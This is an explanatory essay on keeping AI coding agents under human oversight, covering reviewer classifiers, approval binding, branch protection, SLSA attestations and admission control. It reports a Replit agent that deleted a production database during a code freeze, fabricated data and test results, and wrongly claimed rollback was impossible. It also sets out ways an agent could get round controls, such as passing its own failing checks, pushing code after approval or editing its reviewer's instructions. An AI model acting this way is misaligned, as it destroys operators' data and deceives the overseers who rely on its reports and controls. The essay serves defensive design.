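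The evidence that these reviewers work comes mostly from their makers. In Anthropic's study, the classifier blocked 89% of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, far more than the paid testers who saw the same prompts. Apollo Research, a safety company working with Anthropic, then tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, and the share it missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes. OpenAI reports that Codex stops for a human about 200 times less often with Auto-review, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it reviews. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether nearly all requests are harmless or the reviewer is lax. Neither company presents its reviewer as a full replacement for people. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes production changes themselves, and OpenAI says Auto-review is "not a deterministic security guarantee".

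When the reviewer agent passes an action, the Codex app marks it "Approved", with a risk level. As with Kainan and Hershman's review agent, the word doesn't mean that a person agreed.

### The Replit deletion and instructions in a prompt

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin of SaaStr was building an application with the coding agent on Replit, an online development platform. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change anything. According to the AI Incident Database's *Replit* page, the agent reportedly deleted a live production database despite repeated instructions not to make changes, and also produced fake data and fabricated test results. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but his post of 18 July, reproduced by LatestLY, makes clear that it was possible, and he got the data back.

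The freeze was an instruction in a conversation. A model usually follows such instructions, but it can depart from them. When it does, something else has to stop the command, and nothing did here. The agent was working in development but could still reach the production database, which executed the deletion like any other valid command. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent later wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". That isn't evidence of the cause, because a model asked for an explanation will generate a plausible one whether or not it is true.

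Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". Fortune (2025) reports that he announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode in which users can discuss changes without risk to live code. None of these changes depends on the agent obeying a freeze instruction. The separation matters most because an agent with no connection to the production database can't delete it, while rollback limits the damage afterwards.

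Anthropic makes the same distinction in its documentation. Instructions in a prompt or a project file influence what Claude tries to do, but they don't change what Claude Code allows. Auto mode is a partial exception, because its classifier treats a request such as "don't push" as a reason to block pushes. But Claude Code doesn't store the request as a rule. The classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so the request no longer has any effect if Claude Code has condensed a long session and dropped that message. Anthropic tells users who need a guarantee to add a deny rule.

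### Approvals that wait for days

An approval prompt in a terminal works only while somebody is watching the terminal. In auto mode, Claude Code waits two minutes for approval to delete an important directory, then refuses the deletion so that an unattended session can continue with other work. A production rollout may need approval from someone who is asleep or on holiday, and keeping an agent running over a weekend to wait for one answer is wasteful and fragile.

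A durable workflow avoids this by moving the wait out of the agent's process. The platform saves the workflow's progress after each step, so the workflow can stop completely and continue later from where it was. In Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers who build agents on its platform, a function called `waitForApproval()` creates such a pause, which can last for months without an agent running. Cloudflare's example is an expense claim. For the orders service it might go like this:

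1. On Friday at 16:00 the agent submits a request to roll out a new image. The workflow checks the request, saves it and pauses, and the agent's session ends.
2. After four hours, a scheduled task reminds Brandt, the approver.
3. After 24 hours, another task escalates the request to a manager.
4. On Monday Brandt approves. The workflow resumes and rolls out the image.
5. If nobody had answered within seven days, the wait would have ended without an approval, and the workflow would have stopped with an error.

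The intervals come from Cloudflare's sample code. More importantly, the rollout doesn't happen if nobody responds. If the workflow is the only route to production, it also prevents unapproved rollouts, and its history shows that the approval came before the rollout.

The evidence of who approved a request is weaker. In the sample, the function that approves a request takes the approver's name as an argument and stores it with the current time. Cloudflare's workflow saves whatever name the application supplies, so the application has to establish that Brandt was logged in. The developer also decides what Brandt sees. The sample's list of pending requests contains a short description and an amount of zero, with a comment that the real amount would come from the workflow's data.

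A long wait can also leave the approval out of date. If a colleague fixes an urgent bug on Saturday and deploys a newer image, the workflow will replace it on Monday with Friday's version, as Brandt approved. The shop would have to add a step that compares the running version with the one running when the agent made the request, and requires new approval if they differ.

### Binding the approval to the exact call

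*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, October 2026) sets two conditions that an approval must meet to protect anything. An attacker who controls the agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must commit to exactly the action that runs. The second condition comes from European payment rules, which require the code a customer enters to be linked to the amount and payee shown on the screen.

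Their reference design, Agent Step-Up or ASU, puts a gateway between the agent and everything it could change. The gateway runs on a separate machine and holds the credentials for production, while the agent has only a session token. Suppose the limiter is live and the shop keeps the 2,000 from its formula in a setting called `queue_max`. The agent now proposes raising the setting to 4,000. ASU would handle the call as follows:

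1. The agent sends the gateway the call q, which consists of a tool, its arguments and the context, such as the user and the session.
2. The gateway puts the call into a standard form, the effect descriptor Δ = Canon(q). It refuses any argument that the tool's definition doesn't list.
3. It computes the digest h = SHA-256(JCS(Δ)). JCS is a standard way of writing structured data, so that the same content always produces the same bytes.
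4. It consults its policy, which answers allow, deny or challenge. The shop's policy challenges every production change, so the gateway stores Δ and gives the agent nothing except an identifier.
5. Lind opens the approval page on her phone. The gateway generates the page from Δ and sends it directly to her, so it never passes through the agent.
6. Lind approves, and the passkey on her phone signs a challenge, c = SHA-256(JCS({tag, h, id, n, g})). Here tag is a fixed label, id is the identifier, n is a number used only once, and g is the digest of any standing permission she grants at the same time, or empty if she grants none.
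7. The gateway checks the signature against her public key and keeps it as a receipt.
8. The agent asks again with the identifier. The gateway marks the approval as used and executes the stored Δ.

The descriptor for this call, somewhat simplified, would be:

```
tool:       set_config
class:      admin
target:     production/orders
arguments:  key = "queue_max", value = 4000
user:       a.lind
agent:      orders-coder
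session:    s-0417
expires:    2026-10-15 09:20 UTC
```

If the agent changes the arguments in the last step, for example from 4000 to 40000, the digest differs and the gateway runs nothing. The agent also can't reuse the approval the next day. The card on Lind's phone shows every value with its type and lists every target. The agent's explanation appears only in a collapsed box labelled as untrusted. The gateway's processing took a few milliseconds per call on a laptop, so nearly all the delay comes from waiting for Lind.

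Kodathala and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for proofs and counterexamples over any number of sessions. The main guarantees hold under three assumptions:

- The person decides from the trusted part of the card and ignores the agent's explanation.
- Only the owner of the phone can register the first passkey.
- The approval page shows the same action that it asks the phone to sign.

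The third is necessary because a passkey device doesn't display what it signs. Anyone with Lind's public key can use the receipt to verify that her device signed this digest for this request. They can conclude that she saw "4000" on the screen only if the page accurately displayed what her device was signing.

The card also leaves out what the change would do. With 2,000 orders waiting, the limiter currently accepts 40 requests per second and would accept 200 under the new setting. Lind has to know the formula to work that out, and then judge whether the service can handle that rate. Her signature doesn't show whether she did. A digest covers only the arguments, and a label such as `orders:stable` may refer to a different image an hour later, so a rollout request should name its image by digest.

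The paper's experiments used fifteen language models as approvers, and no humans. Each model judged the same requests twice, once from the agent's description and once from the gateway's card. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they saw the description and 98% when they saw the card. With the card, they also refused 16% of the harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. Without the refusals caused by that text, the figure would be about 2%. This is good evidence for generating the card from the call itself, at least for automated reviewers, but the experiments didn't test what a human approver such as Lind would notice on a phone at the end of the day.

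Confirming actions on a phone made no measurable difference compared with a trusted confirmation on the agent's own machine. But the experiments never compromised that machine's display, so they were unlikely to show a difference. Using a phone still keeps the decision off the agent's machine and leaves a signature that an outsider can check.

ASU covers only calls that pass through the gateway, so a production key left on Lind's laptop would let the agent bypass it. The agent's own user approves each action, so a team that wants a second person's approval would need to extend ASU. Kodathala and colleagues don't claim to have originated the basic idea. Ganesan's mandates also use a passkey to sign a digest of a single request. A design that Microsoft accepted in June 2026 binds each approval to one exact action, allows it to be used only once, and doesn't accept a language model's output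 as human approval.

### An audit of ten agent runtimes

Kodathala and colleagues also examined how approvals work in ten agent runtimes, which are the libraries and programs developers use to build and run agents. They wrote test programs for nine of them: LangGraph, CrewAI, Agno, smolagents, Pydantic AI, Google ADK, AutoGen AgentChat, the OpenAI Agents SDK and the Python kit for the Model Context Protocol. They ran each test in an isolated environment, with a stand-in for the model so that the results wouldn't depend on a real one, and logged the outcomes. The tenth, OpenClaw, needs a real model to run, so they only read its released code.

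| Question | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do the arguments stay fixed between approval and execution? | Tests of 8 runtimes | 3 yes, 1 partly, 4 no |
| Does one approval allow only one execution? | Tests of 7 runtimes | 2 yes, 5 only while the run's saved state is intact |
| Is there a limit on approval requests within a run? | Tests of 7 runtimes | None has one |
| Can a third party verify the approval record? | Reading of code and interfaces | None produces such a record |

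Only the OpenAI Agents SDK, AutoGen's approval step for running code, and the Model Context Protocol kit kept the arguments fixed. In the five runtimes with a built-in pause, one model turn could leave 20 requests waiting for an answer.

The last row matters most for verifiable oversight. The runtimes store an approval as an unsigned flag in the run's saved state, which amounts to "approved: true". An auditor who saw that flag couldn't tell whether a person's answer set it or someone edited it later.

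This row is also the least tested. Kodathala and colleagues based it on reading alone, and they exclude such judgements from their counts for that reason. One of the ten, smolagents, has no approval mechanism, so it was very unlikely to produce a record. The conclusion is still plausible, because a signed record would need a key and a format, and both should be visible in a library's interface. But someone who knows one of these projects well might disagree with the reading, and Kodathala and colleagues don't mention contacting the maintainers. The criteria are also six of the seven properties they designed ASU to have, so ASU was always likely to do better than the others.

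The audit covers what each runtime offers a developer by default. A team could close several of the gaps by storing approvals elsewhere, signing them and resuming runs only from a trusted service. The results also go out of date quickly. Agno's handling of repeated use changed between two of the three releases that Kodathala and colleagues tested.

They did not audit Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, another widely used coding agent. They wrote manual test procedures for these products but didn't run them, so the finding about records doesn't extend to the agents most likely to have written the limiter. The companies' documentation gives only a hint. Claude Code keeps its session transcripts in a folder in the user's home directory, and Codex does the same with the transcripts of its automatic reviews. By default, auto mode blocks Claude from writing to its own transcripts, which protects them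 somewhat from the agent but not from Lind.

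## Human review before an agent's change is merged

Lind can edit the transcripts on her laptop, but the merge takes place on the hosting platform, which keeps its own records. Accounts can change a protected branch only under conditions the platform enforces. The shop protects its main branch because the build service makes images from it. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, the default protection blocks only force pushes, which overwrite the branch's history, and deletion of the branch. Administrators have to turn on the other controls.

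| Control | Failure it prevents | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Required reviews | An author merges code that no one else has approved | A review with an account and a verdict |
| Code owners | Someone outside the responsible team approves the change | An approval from a listed owner |
| Required checks | A change reaches the main branch although its tests fail | A result for each check, and who set it |
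| Cancellation of old approvals | Someone adds code after the approval | A dismissed review, then a new one |
| No administrator bypass | An administrator merges without meeting the rules | Where bypass is possible, an override event in the audit log |

On GitHub, the write permission an agent needs to push its branch also lets an account set the result of any check and dismiss the review of an absent colleague who asked for changes. Unless its token grants fewer permissions than its role, `orders-coder` could mark its own failing load test as passed. An administrator can prevent this by accepting the result only from the app that runs the test, and can also restrict who may dismiss reviews. GitHub lets a skipped check satisfy the requirement for that check to pass, so a green merge button doesn't mean that every test ran.

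Code owners are the people or teams listed in a repository file as responsible for particular paths. If several own the same code, one approval is enough, according to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*. Rulesets, the newer form of branch protection, can also require a set number of approvals from up to 15 named teams. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) gives the example of requiring two reviews from the security team for any change to authentication files. The shop could similarly require someone from operations to approve changes to the file that holds `queue_max`.

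By default, GitHub's branch protection doesn't apply to administrators. *Branch protection rules*, the UK Health Security Agency's policy for its own developers, forbids bypassing pull requests. Where bypass is possible, the audit log is limited evidence. *GitHub Audit logs queries*, documentation from the log analysis company Panther, notes that the log reports the bypass without explicitly showing what the person did during it. Panther's suggested query collects the same user's other events from around that time. GitHub's rule insights are more useful here because they show whether each rule passed, failed or was bypassed, and who approved the pull request.

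### When the prompting engineer approves

Giving the agent its own account improves the logs, but if the shop requires only one approval, it also lets Lind approve the agent's pull request herself. If the agent used her credentials instead, GitHub would treat her as the author and refuse her approval.

Lind's approval has some value as a review. She didn't write the limiter, so she can read it much as she would a colleague's code, and she knows what the ticket was meant to achieve. She may well notice a mistake in the formula. But a second reviewer can also question the task itself, which is harder for Lind because her assumptions are already in the prompt. If she forgot that the mobile app retries refused requests, she could easily forget it again while reading the code.

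Review also protects against dishonesty. Lind could tell the agent to add a back door and then approve the change herself, without any colleague seeing the code. Even if she reads the code carefully, her approval therefore counts as self-approval for separation of duties.

GitHub takes this view of its own coding agent, Copilot cloud agent. If a repository requires approvals, the approval of the person who requested the work doesn't count, and someone else has to approve, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. The agent can't approve or merge a pull request, or mark its own as ready for review. When an automation starts the agent on a schedule or after an event, GitHub attributes the pull request to the person who created the automation, and that person can't approve it. If a repository requires no approvals, however, the rule has no effect, and Lind could merge the agent's work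 alone.

GitHub can enforce the rule because it can identify who started Copilot. It can't identify who started `orders-coder`, which runs in the shop's own harness and looks like any other account. The shop could add a required check that looks up who requested the session and fails unless somebody else has approved the change. GitHub tells companies that Copilot's built-in protections are "not sufficient on their own" and recommends rules that require independent review. It calls the person who triggered the agent the first-line reviewer and co-author, and says the approver shares responsibility for the result.

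Running the pipeline on an agent's change requires a separate approval from merging it. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) compares Copilot to an outside contributor in an open-source project. By default, its code doesn't run in the pipeline until a person clicks "Approve and run workflows". This approval matters because pipelines often hold passwords and keys, and the agent may have changed the pipeline's definition. Administrators have been able to turn off the requirement since March 2026, but GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. An auditor shouldn't treat approval to run the pipeline as approval to merge, because any user with write access can give it, and it may come before anyone has seen a test result.

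Copilot's commits name Copilot as the author and the requester as co-author. They are signed and link to the session log, and audit events identify the actor as an agent. Administrators can read the session transcripts on GitHub's website but can't export them, so the link alone is of very little use to an outside auditor.

### GitLab's approval rules

GitLab reaches a similar result by naming Lind as the author of the merge request, as its composite identity does. GitLab's *Merge request approval settings* describes the defaults for paid plans, which differ from GitHub's in several ways:

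| Question | GitHub | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Can the author approve? | No | No, but a project can allow it |
| Can others who added commits approve? | Yes, though a rule can require another person to approve the last push | Yes, unless the project forbids it |
| Does new code cancel an approval? | Only if an administrator turns this on | Yes, unless the project turns it off |

GitLab's stricter default for new code is sensible when an agent may still be working after the review. Its rule against authors approving their own merge requests is weaker than it looks, because by default an author can override it by editing the approval rules for an individual merge request. To prevent this, the organization would have to lock those rules.

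The rule that bars people who added commits from approving a change also depends on whom Git records as the committer. If someone else rebases the branch (replays its commits on top of newer code), Git records that person as the new committer, and the people who wrote the change may then be able to approve it. There is a similar gap if Brandt writes a patch and an agent commits it, because Brandt is then the commit's author but not its committer. GitLab's feature request *Add option to prevent merge request approval* proposes barring commit authors as well.

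GitLab can also require approvers to enter a password or log in again through their company's identity provider. GitLab presents this as a way to meet US rules on electronic signatures. This step also makes it harder for an agent in Brandt's open browser to approve a change, as long as the agent can't complete the login.

### Two commits, one approval and a late push

Suppose Brandt reviews the limiter while the agent is still trying to fix a slow load test:

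```
10:18  orders-coder  pushes commit A (4b7d…)  rate limiter
10:31  orders-coder  pushes commit B (9f2c…)  tests
10:42  t.brandt      approves
10:50  orders-coder  pushes commit C (c07a…)  floor 0.1 -> 0.01
10:55  a.lind        tries to merge
```

Commit C changes one number, so that with 2,000 orders waiting, the service would accept 4 requests per second instead of 40, and a busy sale could nearly stop. Brandt approved the branch when B was its latest commit. Because B contains A's digest, the approval covers both commits, but it can't cover C, which didn't exist yet.

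What happens at 10:55 depends on the settings:

| Setting | Latest commit with a valid approval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub, one approval required, no further rules | B (9f2c…) | The merge succeeds and includes C, which no one has reviewed |
| GitHub, new commits cancel approvals | None | Someone must approve C |
| GitHub, someone other than the pusher must approve the last push | B (9f2c…) | Someone other than `orders-coder` must approve C |
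| GitLab's default | None | Someone must approve C |

If Brandt approves again after reading C, the approval covers `c07a…` and, through it, the two earlier commits.

The last-push rule leaves a loophole if used alone. Lind isn't the pusher, so she can approve C while Brandt's approval of B still counts towards the required number. Every commit then has a person's approval, but C's only approval comes from the person who prompted it. GitHub calls the rule a compromise for pull requests with many reviewers and says that cancelling old approvals is safer if a team worries about someone adding unapproved code. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns of attackers who add dangerous code just before a merge. UKHSA requires both the last-push rule and the cancelling of old approvals.

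The platforms check the diff, the set of changed lines, to decide whether an approval is still valid, rather than just comparing commit digests. GitHub stores the diff as it stood when the reviewer approved, and GitLab computes a patch-id, an identifier for the diff. If the agent had rebased its branch at 10:50 instead of pushing C, both commits would have new digests, but the changes could be identical, in which case GitLab would keep Brandt's approval. This saves reviewers from rereading the same lines after a routine rebase. But the approval would then apply to commits that Brandt never saw, on top of code that may have changed, for example if a colleague had altered a function that the limiter calls.

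GitHub is stricter in one respect. If either of its two settings is on, it cancels an approval when the merge base (the last commit that the branch shares with the main branch) introduces new changes. According to GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023), approvals usually remain valid when the merge base introduces none.

The merge can change the digest again. With squash merging, GitHub combines A, B and C into one new commit on the main branch. An auditor who starts from the running image will find that commit's digest, and needs a record that connects it to the pull request and the version Brandt approved.

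### The SLSA source track

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a security standard for software supply chains. One part covers build provenance. Another, the source track, sets out what a company has to show about how a revision of its code came to exist. SLSA's *Source* defines four levels, each of which includes the ones below it:

| Level | What it demands |
|---|---|
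| 1 | Version control, with a fixed identifier for each revision |
| 2 | An unbroken history of the branch, and attestations made at the time that show who changed it, when and under which controls |
| 3 | Continuous enforcement of the controls the company has chosen |
| 4 | Agreement by two trusted persons to every change on a protected branch |

Continuous enforcement matters because an administrator can turn off branch protection, push a commit and turn protection back on a minute later, leaving the settings page looking the same as before. SLSA requires the platform to track each control from a specific starting revision. Any revision added while the control is off breaks continuity, and the company can claim the control again only from a new starting revision.

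Two-party review requires either that the uploader and the reviewer be different trusted people or that two different trusted people review the change. The approval must cover the final revision, so Brandt's approval of revision B does not allow revision C to be merged. It also applies only to one context, such as one branch of one repository. Until 2023, GitHub combined approvals from different pull requests, so a change could reach a protected branch even if no single pull request had the required approvals.

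SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. An agent therefore can't be either party, and Lind's approval of her own agent's work isn't enough. It is less clear who uploaded the limiter. If Lind uploaded it through the agent, Brandt's review is enough. If the agent is the uploader, two people have to review the change, and Lind could be one of them. The second reading is stricter and is the better rule for the shop, because under the first Lind could count as one of the two parties without having read the code. Under Copilot's rules, however, Lind's approval doesn't count, so the shop would need two other reviewers, or some other record that Lind had agreed to the final version.

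SLSA also lets a company permanently exempt some automation, which it calls trusted robots, from two-party review. Its examples are Dependabot, which proposes updates to software libraries, and programs that move code between repositories. A robot qualifies only if no single person can influence its identity or code. A coding agent fits this description poorly, because whoever writes the prompt largely determines what the agent produces, even if nobody touches its code. The definition doesn't mention prompts, though, so a company could try to claim the exception. SLSA's *Source requirements*, an early draft, listed guidance on trusted robots as unfinished. Anyone relying on a claim of Level 4 would need to know which accounts are exempt.

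### AI reviewers as approvers

Copilot also reviews code, which GitHub says usually takes less than 30 seconds. It can use the whole repository for context, so if the mobile app's code is in the same repository, it might find the retries that Brandt didn't think to look for. The shop can also configure it to review every new push. GitHub estimates that each review costs between $0.05 and $5 in AI credits, depending on the effort level. In August, GitHub (2026) extended automatic reviews to very large pull requests and to those written by bots, including its own coding agent.

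When GitHub Copilot reviews a pull request, by default it leaves comments that don't count towards the required approvals. In September, GitHub announced a public preview in which administrators can let Copilot's approval count "the same way a teammate's approval would" (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). Administrators can limit this to certain file paths, and new commits cancel the approval.

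GitHub still says that a human must review and merge its coding agent's pull requests. But if the shop requires one approval and Copilot supplies it, the approval rule no longer ensures that a second person has looked at the code. Lind might only have to press the merge button. GitHub (2022) had added a setting to stop people from using automated jobs to meet the approval requirement without review by another user. An AI reviewer does far more than a job that approves everything, but its approval doesn't show that another person agreed either.

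Copilot's reviewer also may not give a fully independent opinion. By default, GitHub's coding agent has this reviewer check its work before it finishes, and tries to fix the problems the reviewer finds. A later approval from the same reviewer therefore adds less than it seems to, because the agent has already changed the code in response to its comments.

Copilot also reads its review instructions from the branch under review. This lets teams test new instructions before merging them, but an agent could change the instructions used to review its own code. GitHub recommends requiring human review for changes to the instruction files. Copilot doesn't review some other files, including `package.json`, which lists the outside libraries a program uses, so its approval of a pull request may not cover everything in it.

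GitHub advises customers to add a human review to Copilot's review. The shop could enforce this with a rule that counts only approvals from members of a named team, and keep automated accounts off that team. Copilot could then look for mistakes without replacing Brandt.

### From a database entry to an attestation

Brandt's approval is an entry in the platform's database, so an auditor has to trust the platform, and platforms make mistakes. GitHub's *False-alert flags will appear in audit logs* (2023) reports that a bug created false records of overridden branch protection between 6 and 11 January that year. GitHub rightly kept the entries and marked them as false alerts, but outsiders had to rely on GitHub to tell them which entries were false.

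SLSA's answer is for the platform to issue attestations when the branch changes. It mentions a code-review attestation as one example, but leaves the format to each platform. For the limiter, a simplified version might contain:

```
subject:      commit e5a3… on main
made from:    pull request 318, last commit c07a…
written by:   agents/orders-coder, requested by a.lind
approved by:  t.brandt, commit c07a…, 10:58 UTC
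merged:       11:01 UTC
signed by:    git.shop.example
```

This connects the squashed commit to the version Brandt approved. An auditor can check the signature without access to the shop's account. Once the auditor has a copy of the entry, neither the shop nor the platform can change the entry without contradicting that copy.

SLSA also defines a summary attestation, which gives only the level a revision has reached. Its permitted values end at Level 3, although the standard has four levels. This may be left over from the early draft, where Level 3 already required two people. To confirm two-party review, a reader therefore needs the review attestation itself or an additional property whose meaning the company has documented.

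Who signs the attestation also matters. If an organization exports the approval with its own script and signs it with its own key, the auditor has to trust the organization instead of the platform. An export made a year later shows only what the database contained on the day of the export. SLSA therefore requires the platform to create the evidence at the time of the change, before a dispute gives anyone a reason to alter it.

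## Checks before software is released and run

Brandt approved commit `c07a…`, and the hosting platform merged it as `e5a3…`. The cluster never looks at either commit, because it runs container images. To connect Brandt's approval with the code that serves customers, the shop needs evidence for each step in between:

1. The review attestation connects `c07a…`, the version Brandt approved, with `e5a3…` on the main branch.
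2. The build service makes an image from `e5a3…` and signs build provenance, an attestation that contains both the commit and the image's digest, `71d0…`.
3. The deployment file requests the image by that digest, not by a movable label such as `orders:stable`.
4. Before the image starts, the cluster checks the signatures and compares the digests. This is admission control, and it ends with the cluster accepting or refusing the workload.

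A matching digest shows that nobody has altered the image, but not where it came from. Kalu and Davis (*Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, 2025) argue that signatures matter most when software passes through mirrors, company caches or removable media, because the original registry's access controls don't protect copies stored elsewhere. They consider signing less essential when users download directly from a well-protected registry. The shop needs signatures even for direct downloads, because its registry's access controls can't show which commit an image came from.

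### An in-toto attestation for the rate limiter

An in-toto attestation puts its statement (the subject, predicate type and predicate) inside a signed envelope. JFrog's *Evidence Envelope* shows the envelope's three parts: the statement encoded as text, a label for the type of content, and one or more signatures. For the limiter's image, with the statement decoded and the identifiers shortened, the result might be:

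```
payloadType:  in-toto statement
payload:
  _type:          Statement v1
  subject:        registry.shop.example/orders
                  sha256: 71d0…
  predicateType:  SLSA provenance v1
  predicate:
    buildType:             container image from Git
    externalParameters:    repository git.shop.example/orders
                           branch main
    resolvedDependencies:  git.shop.example/orders
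                           gitCommit: e5a3…
    builder:               build.shop.example
    finishedOn:            2026-10-14 11:05:02 UTC
signatures:   keyid build-1, sig MEUC…
```

Anyone can decode and read the payload. According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, software matches the subject by digest alone, so the attestation still applies if the shop copies the image to another registry under a new name.

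The most important line for human oversight is the one with the commit, because the branch name doesn't identify the code when `main` moves with every merge. The commit is listed in `resolvedDependencies`, but SLSA requires only a best effort at completeness there, even at its highest build level, so a build service could meet that level without recording the commit. The shop has to reject provenance that lacks it. The list can also include commits from other repositories, so the check must look for the orders repository by name. Otherwise, it could accept a reviewed commit from a library when the commit in the orders service was never reviewed.

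### The SLSA build levels

SLSA's Build track ranks builds by how hard it is to falsify their provenance. This matters with coding agents because they can often edit build scripts.

| Level | What it demands | What an agent that controls the build script might still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Supply any image without explanation |
| 1 | Provenance, which may be unsigned | Write false provenance |
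| 2 | Provenance that a hosted build platform generates and signs | Steal the signing key if the script can reach it |
| 3 | A platform that isolates builds from each other and keeps the key away from build scripts | Build harmful code from the recorded commit |

Even SLSA Level 1 helps against mistakes, such as a release from a commit that was never in the shared repository. Level 2 also reveals changes made after the build. In the Codecov attack, for example, someone used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file where customers downloaded the product. According to SLSA, provenance would have shown that the file didn't come from the expected build, but this would have helped only customers who checked.

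The SolarWinds attackers compromised the build platform and inserted malicious code during each build. Level 3 makes such an attack much harder for an outsider, but it doesn't protect against a malicious insider who runs the platform. That insider could attach valid provenance to an image with a back door. Anyone outside the shop who relies on its provenance therefore needs some reason to trust whoever operates `build.shop.example`.

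None of the levels covers the quality of the code. If Brandt overlooks a line in the build script that downloads an unknown program, a Level 3 platform will run it and issue accurate provenance, possibly without listing the download.

### Deployment approvals

Once the image is in the registry, someone may still have to decide when customers get it. This decision is separate from approving the code, because the evening before a sale might be a bad time to introduce even a correct limiter.

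On GitHub, a deployment job can belong to an environment, such as `production`, and must meet that environment's conditions before it starts. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, administrators can list up to six people or teams as required reviewers, but one approval is enough, and a reviewer needs only read access to the repository. Administrators can also restrict which branches may deploy, or set a waiting period of up to 30 days. A waiting period gives colleagues time to object, but if nobody does, the record doesn't show whether anyone looked.

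GitHub withholds the environment's secrets from the job until a reviewer approves. If the production credentials are stored only in that environment, an agent can't avoid the review by moving the deployment commands into another job, because that job would not have the credentials.

The ban on self-review is optional and didn't exist before October 2023. Until then, a required reviewer could start a deployment and then approve it, as GitHub's *Actions* (2023) acknowledges. An approval therefore proves that two people took part only if the ban was on at the time. Even with the ban on, Lind can presumably approve a run that `orders-coder` started under its own account, which is the same gap as in pull requests.

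By default, GitLab doesn't let the person who triggered a pipeline approve its deployment, though a project can lift this restriction. According to GitLab's *Deployment approvals*, someone must still run the deployment job by hand after it is approved. A person who belongs to several approver groups can give only one approval. GitLab keeps a history of approvals and rejections, but administrators can approve any deployment, so an auditor should check whether the approver was an administrator.

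On both platforms, the reviewer approves a job, so the approval covers a particular image only if the job deploys a fixed digest. Nirmata's *Supply Chain Security with GitHub Artifact Attestations and Kyverno* (2026) shows a workflow in which the build step outputs the digest and later steps use it to create attestations. The shop could pass the same digest to its deployment job. Otherwise, the job might look up `orders:stable` only after Brandt has approved it.

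GitHub is also previewing custom rules that let outside services approve deployments automatically. A monitoring service could approve the limiter because error rates are low, with no person involved.

### Admission control with Kyverno and Binary Authorization

A deployment approval protects only one route to the cluster, whereas admission control applies to every request made through the cluster's programming interface, including a command typed on Lind's laptop. Kubernetes checks who sent the request and whether they have permission, then runs its admission controllers before storing it.

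Kyverno is an open-source policy engine that teams install in their own clusters. Its *ImageValidatingPolicy* rules extract the images from a request and verify their signatures and attestations. Binary Authorization is Google Cloud's service for controlling which images may run.

| Question | Kyverno | Binary Authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Where can a team use it? | On Kubernetes clusters generally | On Google's platforms, including its Kubernetes service, GKE |
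| What does it usually check? | Signatures, and fields inside attestations | Whether signers that the policy lists have signed the image's digest |
| How does an emergency override work? | The team defines the exceptions | Someone adds a label to the workload's description |
| Where are the results? | In policy reports, which the team has to keep | In Google Cloud's audit logs |

Kyverno is the better fit if the shop wants the cluster itself to compare the commit in the provenance with the reviewed one. With Binary Authorization, the shop would more naturally run this comparison in its pipeline and have a separate service sign the image's digest if everything matches. This makes the cluster's rule simpler, but anyone who controls that service's key can approve any image.

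The review attestation needs extra work with either tool, because its subject is a commit and the cluster starts with an image. In an example from Kyverno, the code-review attestation has an image as its subject. To produce one, the shop could have a trusted release service find the review of `e5a3…`, check it, and sign a corresponding statement about `71d0…`. Alternatively, the admission controller could request the original from the hosting platform. In plain pseudocode, the second version of the shop's policy would be:

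```
when anyone asks to start or change an orders workload:

  for each image in the request:
    refuse unless the request gives the image's digest

    P = provenance for that digest, signed by build.shop.example
    refuse unless P exists and its signature is valid
    refuse unless P has the expected build type and parameters
    refuse unless P lists exactly one commit
                  from git.shop.example/orders

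    C = that commit
    R = review attestation for C, signed by git.shop.example
    refuse unless R exists and its signature is valid
    refuse unless the approved version is the last version
                  of the pull request that became C
    refuse unless an approver in R
                  has an account assigned to a person,
                  was on the orders team at the time,
                  and neither wrote nor requested the change

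  allow

if any lookup fails: refuse
```

The checks on P follow the verification steps in SLSA's *Build*, which also recommends rejecting unknown parameters. The checks on R are the shop's own and would stop the late push from the previous section, because an approval of commit `9f2c…` doesn't cover a pull request whose last commit is `c07a…`.

A rule this strict will also block ready-made images, such as a logging program that runs beside the orders service, because nobody at the shop reviewed their source. The shop would have to exempt each of those images by its digest. Exempting a whole registry would be easier, but an agent with permission to upload there could then bypass the policy.

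The last line of the policy also means that the cluster can't start new copies of the orders service while the hosting platform is down. A company can avoid this by accepting images whenever the check fails to respond, but then it can no longer claim that every running image passed the check. The check also happens only when someone creates or changes a workload, so if Brandt withdraws his approval an hour later, the containers that have already started keep running.

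### What a valid attestation can establish

A build service could add a field called `codeReviewed: true` to its provenance. SLSA uses a very similar name to illustrate how vendors can add their own fields. The signature would be valid, but the build service only packages code and has no direct evidence of who read it.

Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes a rule for such cases. Each source of evidence has a profile, which someone outside the agent's control maintains, listing the properties that the source may establish. For a passing piece of evidence e,

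TrustedProps(e) = properties(e) ∩ Cap(source(e))

where properties(e) is what the evidence claims and Cap is the source's profile. The build service claims "built from `e5a3…`" and "reviewed by a person", but its profile contains only the first, so only the first counts. The strict version of Koch's design rejects the whole item for claiming too much.

For every property a release requires, there must be passing evidence that is trusted to establish it. If an organization requires both a known source commit and human authority, provenance alone isn't enough, even at SLSA Level 3, and the review attestation must establish the human authority. Any contradictory result blocks the release, so a team can't override a recorded load test failure by rerunning the test until it passes.

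Koch applies the same limit to safety. The limiter's load test may establish that the service handled a certain number of requests from the test client, but it can't establish that the limiter is safe during a sale, when the mobile app's retries add to the load.

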